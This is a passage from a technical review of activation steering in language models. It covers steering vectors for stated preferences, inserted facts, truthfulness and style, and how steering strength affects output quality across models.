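After the user said "I can't stand jazz music", one version of the memory made the 9B model recommend Miles Davis and Bill Evans as cooking music. This happened because of what Jumle subtracted when making the vector.

The effect of each sentence can be treated as a topic plus an attitude. "I can't stand jazz music" is jazz + dislike, and its opposite, "I'm a huge jazz fan", is jazz + like. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the topic and leaves dislike − like, which points away from jazz. Subtracting an average of sentences expressing dislike of rock, pop and other genres instead cancels the dislike and leaves jazz minus the other genres, which points towards jazz. Subtracting nothing keeps both parts, but the topic dominates because models represent negation weakly.

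Jumle compared the three versions at a coefficient of 1. The numbers below are changes in the judge's score, and a positive number means the replies avoided what the user disliked.

| What Jumle subtracted | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite sentence | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| The average of eight similar dislikes | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| Nothing | −0.25 | −0.31 |

The reversal rests on only seven dislikes in the smaller model and eight in the larger. But when the average of similar dislikes was subtracted, steering went the wrong way for every one of them, as Jumle had predicted. For preferences stated positively, all three versions pushed in the right direction. Stolfo and colleagues seem to have found the same effect with forbidden words, since their vectors built from instructions to avoid a word made that word more likely. A vector for avoiding something therefore needs to be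 built by subtracting the opposite. Subtracting the average of several other traits, the usual alternative for traits with no obvious opposite, is risky here.

### When the vector sits on a name

A vector can supply a fact if it is added at the right token. In *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023) trained a small add-on that turns a sentence about a person into a vector. They added this vector only to the activation at the person's name, and asked GPT-J, an early open model with 6 billion parameters, to choose the person's occupation from 28 options. When the prompt gave only a first name, the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5% to 66%. When the prompt included a sentence from the person's biography, the vector raised accuracy from 55% to 71%.

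The vector beat the written sentence mainly because GPT-J often failed to use facts in its prompt. Newer models use such facts far more reliably, as Jumle's scores of 96% and 98% show. The steered text also contained claims beyond the inserted fact. With a vector for opera applied to Leonhard Euler's name, GPT-J's output described the mathematician as an opera composer and also gave his birthplace as Venice.

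In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a vector for Gemma 3 12B to represent a codename such as "City 12345". They added the vector only at the codename's tokens, and the training examples gave only distances and directions from the coded city to real ones. The steered model could then sometimes name the real city and answer other questions about it. A simpler vector, the average activation for the city's real name minus the activation for the codename, pointed in a very different direction but also worked well in early layers. Where a vector is added may therefore matter more than how it is trained.

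These results fit Jumle's account. A vector on the name is just as fixed, but the model can attend to it when a question mentions that name, so it can still work out what each question needs. The vector also has to supply little information. Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the model already represents the city, and that the vector connects the codename to that representation. What the model then writes about the city's food or history comes from its own weights. Jumle did not test vectors placed on a single word, such as "dog" in a question about the dog, so it is still unknown whether this method could work for a user's private facts.

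### Steering towards truthfulness

In research on truthfulness, one fixed vector has made models answer hundreds of different factual questions better, which seems at first to contradict the claim that steering does not supply facts. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. One question is about what shape scholars once thought the Earth was, and the correct answer is round.

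Attention in each layer consists of several units, called heads, that work in parallel. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each head's output to separate true answers from false ones. In LLaMA-7B, the classifiers were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own written answers. The activations therefore contained information about what was true even when the model wrote something false. Li and colleagues picked the 48 heads with the best classifiers and, at every token, shifted each head's output in the direction from the average for false answers to the average for true ones.

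The main score combined truthfulness with informativeness, so a model could not score well by declining every question. Steering raised it from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. In LLaMA-7B, the score was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction and 42.3% with the difference of means. The improvement therefore depended on the direction and not just on disturbing the model.

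The method adds the same vector to a layer for every question, however many heads it shifts. That vector can't contain the Earth's shape along with the answers to 816 other questions. It can still help because the model has already learned many of these answers, and much the same change makes the true answer more likely and the popular mistake less likely on most of the questions. In the notation above, this is a large c. If the model has never learned the answer, the vector can at best make it decline to answer. Li and colleagues found that stronger steering produced more replies of "I have no comment", which count as truthful but don't answer the question.

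The vector also raised accuracy on other sets of questions, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. In both tests, the model only had to give the true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4. The gains show that the preference for true answers carries over to other subjects, but they don't show that the model could recall more facts.

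*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) shows more directly that such a direction depends little on the facts. Models labelled statements as true or false while the researchers steered them along a truth direction. Steering reversed almost every label in Llama, Mistral and SmolLM models, but as few as 58% in Qwen on some data. If the vector had supplied knowledge, it would have corrected the wrong labels and left the right ones unchanged.

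According to *Steering When Necessary* (2025), Li and colleagues' method has the same weakness because it steers every answer equally hard, which can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The paper's own method adjusts the strength as the model writes and does not steer answers that seem correct. It scored much higher on TruthfulQA.

Other successors report gains on newer models. *REAL* (2025), which changes how researchers choose the heads, raised the truthfulness of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 57.5% to 80.6%. Informativeness rose from 25.8% to 39.8%, so most answers were still uninformative. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses a linear approximation of the model's layers to calculate how to steer. It raised Llama 3 8B's combined score by about 17% and kept informativeness above 96%. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts steering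 vectors into permanent changes to the weights. It made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B prefer true answers more often than three rival methods did, at similar performance on mathematics, code and common-sense questions.

Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found no gain from a re-implementation of Li and colleagues' method on Llama 3 8B Instruct. On 100 TruthfulQA questions, 56% of the steered answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 58% without steering. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that steering does harm. Asking the model to reason before answering raised the score by 12 points on 200 questions. Sun tried coefficients only up to 5, whereas Li and colleagues settled on 15 for LLaMA-7B. Still, the result suggests that gains on 2023 models may not carry over to models with more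 training in answering questions well.

Sun's results also show how much these scores depend on the judge. The same unsteered answers to all 817 questions scored 61.1% with Llama 3.3 70B as judge and 39.4% with GPT-6 Astra. Asking the model to criticise and rewrite its answers raised the score by 3.1 points with the first judge and lowered it by 3.9 with the second. Sun did not have the second judge score the steered answers or the ones with reasoning, so the 12-point gain could also be smaller with GPT-6 Astra.

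### Editing weights and using the prompt

To insert a particular fact, researchers usually edit the model's weights or put the fact in the prompt. A weight edit, like fine-tuning, can act selectively because its effect depends on the layer's input activation h. In simplified form, the edit changes a weight matrix W to W + ukᵀ, so the layer's output changes from Wh to Wh + (k·h)u. Here k is a direction typical of the fact's subject, u is the change that encodes the new fact, and k·h measures how far h lies along k. For example, suppose k = (1, 0) and u = (0, 2). If the subject's activation is (3, 1), then k·h is 3 and the edit adds (0, 6). If another subject's activation is (0, 4), then k·h is 0 and the edit adds nothing. A steering vector would add the same numbers in both cases.

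*EvoEdit* (2025) summarises the best-known methods. ROME finds the activations in the middle layers that matter for recalling a fact and adjusts the weights there. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers to insert many facts at once. AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that should leave the model's existing knowledge intact.

Jumle's memory stored its vectors with the same kind of formula, so selectivity alone is not enough to supply facts. ROME and MEMIT write at the subject's position in the middle layers, where later attention can use the information, and they optimise what they write until the model produces the right answer. Jumle stored an unoptimised average and added it over the whole conversation.

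Editing weights has its own problems. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), 50 edits with either ROME or MEMIT reduced a small Llama model's accuracy on TriviaQA and school mathematics to about zero. AlphaEdit kept the model stable, but a stable model may still not use the new fact widely. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) inserted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, such as the claim that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave the model tasks where the fact mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven. The model mostly failed these tests when edited with AlphaEdit, but passed them when given a convincing prompt, except on the most absurd facts.

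However, the prompted model often dropped the false fact when another model argued against it over several turns. A model trained further on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, held up much better under the same pressure. Slocum and colleagues used false facts, some of which contradicted basic science, so the model had good reason to abandon them. A dog's name contradicts nothing the model has learned. For facts like that, prompting is the simplest choice and the one that worked in 96% to 98% of Jumle's tests.

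Steering can still help a model use a fact that is already in the prompt. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) tested vectors that make models rely more on text in the prompt. Accuracy rose when that text contained updated information that contradicted what the model had learned, and stayed about the same when no text was provided. When the text was irrelevant or misleading, the models still relied on it more, and accuracy fell significantly in every model and with every steering method.

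### Changing style without changing facts

Someone who steers a customer-service reply to sound warmer wants the name, the order number and the product to stay the same. A style vector can interfere with these details if it contains traces of the subject matter of the texts it came from, or if it disturbs the model enough to cause errors in them.

The vector for Jumle's dislikes is the clearest case of a vector capturing content along with an attitude. It was meant to represent a negative opinion but mostly represented the topic of jazz. Subtracting a carefully chosen opposite removes a topic that both sides share, but a topic that appears on only one side stays in the vector. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses a similar problem in vectors that change how a model reasons about mathematics. Its method identifies directions associated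 with content and removes them before averaging.

Removing the topic from a steering vector doesn't guarantee accurate answers. Wang, Yao and Chen built their vectors to exclude the subject matter, but scientific accuracy still fell when they steered explanations to be simpler. Simpler explanations may leave out qualifications that make a statement correct, in which case the simpler style itself reduces accuracy.

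Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization*, tried to prevent steering from changing facts. Their system replaces each name, order number and product in a customer's message with a placeholder. It then steers the model towards an empathetic or formal style and puts the original values back into the reply. They also built the style vectors from text with placeholders, so that the vectors could not pick up real names or numbers.

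In a comparison on 100 cases with Llama 2 7B Chat, the system's empathetic replies contained 0.56% of the details from the customer's message, while replies produced with steering alone contained none. The difference was statistically significant, but a company could not use either system. Across six Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the average share of details included ranged from 1.2% to 3.7%. The system can restore a detail only if the model writes the placeholder for it, which the models evidently seldom did.

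These percentages exaggerate the loss somewhat, because the list of details included labels for the customer's mood and the urgency of the request, which a good reply would not repeat. The comparison had no unsteered replies, so it can't show how much of the loss steering caused. It also doesn't test whether placeholders make a cleaner style vector, because Shrivastava and colleagues used the same vector in both conditions.

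## How the effect changes as the strength rises

As the coefficient rises, the target trait usually stays rare at first, then becomes common over a fairly short range, and is finally replaced by text that repeats a few words. Even the smallest coefficients harm the model's general predictions, though only very slightly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived much of this pattern mathematically for a simplified language model, then looked for it in eleven transformers.

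### The simplified model

In the simplified model, concepts are sets of tokens, all the same size, and no token belongs to more than one. One example in the paper has nine tokens in three concepts: lowercase letters, capitals and Greek letters. The text so far, called the context, contains tokens from only one concept, but the next token can come from any. Each token has two possible probabilities, a higher one after a context from its own concept and a lower one after any other context. For instance, "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

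This model stores one activation h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits. It has no attention, stacked layers or normalisation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities match those in the data exactly. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed set of tokens.

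With these assumptions, steering changes every logit in a straight line, because W(h + αv) equals Wh + αWv. The steering vector v is a difference between two mean activations, so Wv is the difference between the mean logits in contexts with the concept and the mean logits in contexts without it. In a perfectly trained model, each logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, and that constant cancels when the logits become probabilities. What remains is a fixed amount per unit of coefficient for each token z:

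M(z) = average of log p(z) in contexts with the concept − average of log p(z) in contexts without it

The steered probability is then

p(z, α) = p(z, 0) · exp(αM(z)) / S(α)

where S(α) is the sum of p(z, 0) · exp(αM(z)) over all tokens, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. M(z) is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

### An example with three tokens

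Suppose the only possible next tokens are "the", "happy" and "ecstatic", with logits of 3, 1 and −2. Steering towards joy raises these logits by 0, 1 and 2 per unit of coefficient. At a coefficient of 2, the logits become 3, 3 and 2. Raising e to each of these powers gives 20.1, 20.1 and 7.4, and dividing by the total of 47.6 gives probabilities of 42%, 42% and 16%.

| Coefficient | Logits | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Either joy word |
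|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1, −2 | 88% | 12% | 0.6% | 12% |
| 2 | 3, 3, 2 | 42% | 42% | 16% | 58% |
| 3 | 3, 4, 4 | 16% | 42% | 42% | 84% |
| 5 | 3, 6, 8 | 0.6% | 12% | 88% | 99% |

The probability of "happy" goes from 12% to 42% and back to 12%, although steering raises its logit the whole time. The probability peaks at 45%, at a coefficient of 2.5, then falls because the logit of "ecstatic" rises faster and the probabilities have to add up to 100%.

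### Why most tokens peak and the concept does not

The rate at which a token's probability changes with the coefficient is

p(z, α) × (M(z) − average M)

where the average weights each token by its current probability. A token therefore gains while its M is above the average and loses once the average has passed it. In the example, the average is 0.13 at a coefficient of 0, 0.73 at 2 and 1.27 at 3. "Happy" has an M of 1, so it peaks in between.

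Steering keeps moving probability towards tokens with a high M, so the average M can only go up. Its rate of change is the variance of M, which is never negative. Each token's probability can therefore peak only once. Tokens with the highest M never stop rising, and those with the lowest fall throughout, as "the" does here. Tokens outside the target concept have a lower M than any token inside it, so they peak earlier.

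Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer from this that there is a useful range of coefficients, where words for the concept have become likely but a few of them do not yet hold most of the probability. The positions of the peaks depend on the starting probabilities, and therefore on the prompt, so the best coefficient for one prompt may be too strong for another.

The total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve. Its log-odds rise at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. The first average is always positive and the second is never positive, so the concept's total probability rises at every coefficient, even when most of its tokens are losing probability. If the difference were constant, the log-odds would rise in a straight line and the probability would follow a sigmoid. In practice the difference varies, which stretches the curve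 in some places and compresses it in others. For the two joy words, the log-odds rise by about 1.1 per unit between coefficients of 0 and 2, but by 1.7 between 3 and 5, because "ecstatic" by then holds most of the pair's probability.

Other concepts mostly disappear. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that a concept with neither the highest nor the lowest values of M returns to its unsteered level under strong steering, but in their formula its probability goes to zero.

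The S-shape helps explain why a small coefficient can seem to have no effect. Suppose 0.1% of a model's replies show a trait and steering adds 2 to the log-odds. The share rises to 0.7%, but a few dozen samples would probably include no replies with the trait.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found separate evidence for this curve in Llama 3.1 8B, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked the model whether it would say statements typical of personas such as a psychopath or a narcissist, and measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The log-odds of the persona's answer changed roughly linearly with the steering coefficient between −3 and 3 for the harmful personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for two nihilistic ones. At much larger coefficients this pattern broke down. A formula that assumes the linear relationship predicted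 the probabilities at coefficients left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98. The researchers fitted the formula to averages over many questions, so single questions may behave differently.

### How the loss grows

Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −log p for the tokens that actually come next, and perplexity is e raised to that number. For small coefficients, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that

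increase in loss ≈ ½ · V · α²

where V is the variance of M over the possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss, and at a minimum the slope is zero. The variance appears because adding the same amount to every logit would change no probabilities. Only differences between tokens do harm.

If the unsteered probabilities in the three-token example are correct, a coefficient of 0.1 adds about 0.0006 to the loss and a coefficient of 0.2 adds about 0.0027, a little over four times as much. A coefficient of 2 adds 0.47.

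Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always worsens a model's overall performance, measured by its loss across all kinds of text. This is consistent with Turner and colleagues' finding that a wedding vector improved predictions on sentences about weddings. Because real models are not perfectly trained, a very small overall improvement is still mathematically possible.

### The limit at very large coefficients

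The loss can't keep growing with the square of the coefficient in a real transformer, because of normalisation. Later layers read normalised copies of the activation, so what they add to the residual stream stays within fixed bounds however large α becomes. Eventually αv is far larger than everything else in the sum, and the final normalisation leaves only the direction of v:

logits → W · norm(v)

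For large negative coefficients, the limit is W · norm(−v). Neither limit contains h, so the output no longer depends on the prompt.

For example, two prompts might have activations of (2, 3) and (−4, 5). Dividing each by its root mean square gives (0.78, 1.18) and (−0.88, 1.10), which are easy to tell apart. Adding the steering vector (3, 1) with a coefficient of 100 changes the activations to (302, 103) and (296, 105), which normalise to (1.34, 0.46) and (1.33, 0.47). The two prompts now lead to almost the same probabilities for the next token.

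In the simplified model, which has no normalisation, all the probability ends up on the tokens with the highest M. In a transformer, normalisation keeps the logits finite, so several tokens can share the probability even in the limit. The loss levels off because the model makes the same prediction whatever text it receives.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered language models towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine. The models ranged from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, and included three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. For each concept, the researchers usually averaged activations over 500 texts that showed it and 500 that did not.

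To test the prediction about single tokens, the researchers took the eight most likely tokens at a coefficient of 200 and traced how their probabilities changed as the coefficient rose from zero. Most rose and then fell, and a few kept rising, as predicted. The tokens for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and those for evil included "murderous" and "destruction". The pattern also appeared with only ten texts on each side. When the researchers steered early layers, however, the tokens that became most likely were often unrelated to the concept.

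The formula is less reliable for predicting which tokens come to dominate. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered the final layer, these were generally the tokens with extreme values of M, but this did not hold in the middle layers. That is unsurprising, since the simplified model leaves out everything that later layers do to the steered activation.

Loss changed as predicted in every model. On a million tokens of web text, it rose as the coefficient moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at the extremes. Steering towards evil also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

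The predicted S-curve had weaker support. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at each steering coefficient and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were S-shaped, but the researchers call the prediction only partially verified. The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying. Results were erratic when they steered early layers, and less consistent in Llama 2 than in the other models.

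In some cases the curve did not hold because, over a range of coefficients, the most likely next token was a hyphen or a full stop, and the model produced degenerate text instead of words related to the concept. The simplified model can't produce this failure, because only tokens in the target concept have a positive M. In a real model, a steering vector can also raise the logit of a punctuation mark.

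The theory also predicts that the concept's probability keeps rising as strength increases, whereas Bas and Novak found that trait expression peaked and then declined. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports a similar peak in text. The concept appeared most often at about 40% of the range of strengths tested, and fluency held until that point and then collapsed. The decline may occur simply because broken text stops showing the trait. In the same study's image generation experiments, the concept kept appearing more often over the whole range, and the images became less coherent only gradually.

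### Steered summaries

The summaries that Braun and colleagues steered covered chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The researchers built most of their vectors from 100 pairs of texts and used coefficients from −5 to 5, usually on 250 articles per setting. They also tried adding an instruction to the prompt, such as to emphasise positive outcomes or use simple language. These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B on news articles, where a positive coefficient for reading level means simpler text:

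| Property | −2 | −1 | Prompt against | Neutral prompt | Prompt for | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Focus on the main topic (0 to 1) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 14.3 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

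Steering with a coefficient of 1 had about as much effect as prompting on most of these properties. At 2, steering moved sentiment and topic much further than prompting did. The reading level went back up at 2 instead of falling further, and scores for individual summaries varied much more, probably because some of the text had started to degrade. In larger models, prompting matched steering because those models follow instructions better.

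Quality fell substantially in every model at steering strengths beyond 2 in either direction. Toxicity vectors seriously damaged it from a strength of about 1, whereas summaries steered for sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B stayed about equally close to the human-written reference summaries at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. Quality held up under stronger steering in larger models. Braun and colleagues attribute the damage to activations outside the model's normal range.

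The damage came in two stages. First, the model invented facts that suited the trait. One news article reported that Finnair had been criticised over its flights through Ukrainian airspace after the crash of flight MH17. When steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, Llama 3.2 1B wrote that people had praised the airline for reassuring its passengers. At −1.5, it suggested that the pilots might have been partly to blame for the crash.

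Braun and colleagues also ran a human evaluation of 25 summaries per setting and counted contradictions with the source. Llama 3.2 1B had 4 contradictions when unsteered. With sentiment steering it had 10 at a coefficient of −1.5 and 9 at 1.5, and with reading-level steering it had 7 and 5 at the same coefficients. Llama 3.1 8B had 1 when unsteered, 3 and 4 with sentiment steering, and 2 and 1 with reading-level steering. These samples are small, and the differences for the larger model could easily be due to chance. But it makes sense that sentiment steering would cause more errors, because a cheerful summary of bad news has to omit or invent something.

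In the second stage, the model repeated words linked to the trait. At a coefficient of 5 towards toxicity, Llama 3.2 1B wrote one swear word over and over. The large-coefficient limit predicts this kind of repetition, because in that limit the same few tokens are likely at every step, whatever the article is about.

Steering had only small side effects on the other measured properties until the text broke down, except that steering Qwen 3 32B towards toxicity also made its summaries more negative. Steering it towards negative sentiment did not make the summaries more toxic.

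### Why a trait score is not enough

Braun and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate a sample of summaries steered towards simpler language, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Coefficient | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

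Of the steering strengths 0.5, 1.5 and 2, only 0.5 keeps the text fluent enough to use. The text is equally simple at 0.5 and 1.5, and even at 2 it is simpler than with no steering.

This happens because strong steering fills the text with a few words closely tied to the trait, and a judge looking for the trait counts them as evidence of it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues set their judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense. That rule is reasonable for their purpose, which was to measure only whether the concept was present.

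*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes a vector meant to make models explain things by analogy. In a Gemma model, a coefficient of 2 raised the uses of "imagine" from 0–2 to 37–40, and quality scores fell to 1.0–1.4, where 1 is the lowest possible score.

A lenient judge can also report a trait at strengths where it has not yet appeared. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured share of evil replies rose, dipped and then rose again as the strength increased. The first rise came from replies with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. Adding examples of near misses and gibberish to the judge's instructions removed most of the first rise. The judge still accepted repetitive wording, so its scores measured evil more accurately but did not measure the quality of the text.

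Researchers often combine the trait score with a quality score, and the formula determines how much a reply can score when it fails on one of them. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) takes the ordinary average of a concept score and a coherence score, each out of 100. A fluent reply with no trace of the concept gets 50, and so does gibberish full of it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, score the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency from 0 to 2, and use the harmonic mean, which is 3 divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. They set the result to zero if any score is zero, so both of those replies would get zero.

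### Combining a prompt with moderate steering

Combining a prompt with a steering vector gave the best trade-off in Braun and colleagues' experiments. In Gemma 3 12B, prompting for the desired sentiment and steering towards it with a coefficient of 0.5 moved average sentiment to about 0.5 or −0.5. Steering alone needed a coefficient of about 1.5 to do the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with a coefficient of 0.5 shifted sentiment by less than 0.25 on its own and by more than twice as much with the prompt.

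Bigelow and colleagues offer an explanation. They varied both the coefficient and the number of example answers in the prompt, up to 128, and found that the two effects add up in log-odds. If a behaviour starts at log-odds of −3, or about 5%, and a prompt and a vector each add 1.5, either one alone raises the probability to 18% and both together raise it to 50%. Braun and colleagues used instructions rather than example answers, so applying this result to their summaries is an inference, but it fits the finding that the advantage shrank at larger coefficients, where sentiment was already close to its maximum.

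Adding the prompt to steering made text quality worse at the same coefficient, especially when the coefficient was above 1 or below −1. Combining the two helps because it allows a smaller coefficient.

Combining a prompt with steering also made summaries much more toxic at every positive coefficient tested, although neither a prompt nor moderate steering did much alone. At moderate coefficients, the text did not break down completely. Safety training that resists each method alone may therefore fail against the two together.

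Braun and colleagues also tried not adding the vector at any token whose activation was already further along the trait direction than that of the average positive example. This reduced the damage but weakened the steering effect.

Steering alone compared less well with prompting in a broader test by Yang and colleagues, who tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used 500 concepts for the less demanding measurements and 50 for the more demanding ones. As the strength rose, side effects generally grew with the intended effect. No steering method made the models express the concepts more strongly than the main prompting method did without also causing more side effects. One method raised the 9B model's concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2 and worsened the normalised measures of side effects by an average of 0.12. Yang and colleagues did not test steering together with a prompt,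 so their result is consistent with Braun and colleagues' finding that a prompt combined with a small steering coefficient works best.

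## Why the same coefficient acts differently in different models

Braun and colleagues' summaries broke down at coefficients beyond 2, yet Stolfo and colleagues used 20 and Taimeskhanov and colleagues went up to 200. Steering strength can't be compared across these studies by coefficient alone, because a coefficient has no fixed unit. Its effect depends on the length of the steering vector, the length of the activation at the steered layer, and how the model normalises its activations.

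Models can be compared more fairly by relative strength, which is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation, than by coefficient. Even at the same relative strength, though, models can respond differently. In one set of experiments, text collapsed into repetition at a relative strength of about 1.5 in Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.3 in Gemma 3 4B.

### How far a vector turns an activation

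The length of an activation is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, so (3, 4) has a length of 5. Later layers normalise the activation before using it, so they respond mainly to its direction. What matters most is therefore the angle by which steering turns it. If the added vector is at right angles to the activation, the two form the short sides of a right triangle, and

tan(angle) = length of the added vector ÷ length of the activation

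A vector of length 10 turns an activation of length 50 by about 11 degrees, but an activation of length 1,000 by only about 0.6 degrees. Turning the longer activation by 11 degrees would take a vector of length 200.

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, checked this geometry in six models by adding vectors of increasing length along the fixed directions in which individual neurons contribute to the residual stream. Almost all of these vectors were at right angles to the original activation, and the cosines of the measured angles matched the formula to two decimal places. A steering vector that points partly the same way as the activation turns it somewhat less than a perpendicular one of the same length.

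There is also direct evidence that an activation's direction matters more than its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* describes simple classifiers trained to detect truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment from the activations of seven models. Classifiers given only the direction did nearly as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only the length did little better than chance.

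Activation lengths differ between models and also within them. In the Qwen vision-language model that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered, the average length ranged from about 244 to 391 across three neighbouring layers. Lengths can also vary between prompts. "A Geometric Account" found much more of this variation in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen, so the same vector turns some of Gemma's activations much further than others. The paper tentatively attributes this to Gemma normalising each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, as well as normalising the layer's input.

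Researchers also scale the steering vector differently before they multiply it by the coefficient. Suppose the vector has a length of 40 and the activation has a length of 280, which is roughly the proportion in "FearCaut-Qwen". A coefficient of 1 could then mean any of these:

| What the coefficient multiplies | Length added | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|
| The vector scaled to length one | 1 | 0.2° |
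| The vector as computed | 40 | 8° |
| The vector scaled to the activation's length | 280 | 45° |

"FearCaut-Qwen" rejected the last option for its own experiments because it would have pushed activations about seven times further than any contrast in the data and probably produced degenerate text.

### A vector that steered Qwen but not Gemma

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, carried a coefficient from one model to another. They sorted hospital discharge notes into 17 groups of diseases, such as circulatory and respiratory. They made a vector for each group from the average difference between its notes and all the others, using a second network that breaks activations into parts. They then had models write a diagnosis for each of 1,624 notes, adding the vector for the note's group at every token.

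The typical contrast between disease groups had a length of 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B-it and 18.1 in Qwen3-8B-Base. A vector long enough to steer Qwen was about 2% as long as Gemma's contrast. Adding it changed 13 of Gemma's 1,624 answers, and adding a random vector changed 12. The experiment hardly steered Gemma, so accuracy alone could not show whether Gemma responds to the vector.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then set the length of the vector as a fraction of each model's own contrast. With this adjustment, steering increased the number of correct diagnoses in all three models they tested:

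| Model | Fraction of the model's contrast | Answers changed | Extra correct diagnoses per 100 notes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.55–1.77 | 74 | 1.1 | 0.047 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 0.55–1.77 | 136 | 2.3 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 0.55 | 118 | 1.2 | 0.080 |

The Gemma gain alone could be due to chance, but the three results together are unlikely to be (p = 0.00046). Random vectors did not help, and vectors for the wrong disease group made the diagnoses worse.

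These gains are small, given that each vector pointed towards the correct group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that a hospital often knows the relevant specialty in advance, for example from the department using the system. The hospital could instead put that information in the prompt. In a multiple-choice version of the task, telling the model it was a specialist in the right field raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points. The study did not compare that prompt with steering on written diagnoses.

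In the multiple-choice version, the best coefficient also varied widely between models. Every vector had a length of one, and the researchers tried coefficients of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 at every layer. The best coefficient was 3 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 10 in Qwen3.5-9B, 30 in Qwen3-8B and 100 in all six Gemma models. In a separate comparison, a coefficient of 30 raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.038 in Qwen3-8B and lowered it by 0.053 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

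Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that steering easily disrupts the choice of subnetworks, which would explain why this model needed such small coefficients.

Steering raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.04 to 0.08 in the Qwen models, but by less than 0.02 in every Gemma model. Some of that gap may be because the largest coefficient tested was 100. In Gemma-3-4B-it, a random vector of that length changed the probability by only 0.005, so a longer steering vector might have worked better. That explanation is less convincing for the version of Gemma without instruction training, where random vectors of length 100 lowered the probability by 0.035.

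### Measuring relative strength

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines relative strength as

relative strength = |α| × length of the steering vector ÷ average length of the activations

where |α| is the coefficient without its sign and the average comes from unsteered text at the same layer. For a vector at right angles to the activation, this is also the tangent of the angle turned. A relative strength of 0.2 corresponds to about 11 degrees, and 1 corresponds to 45 degrees.

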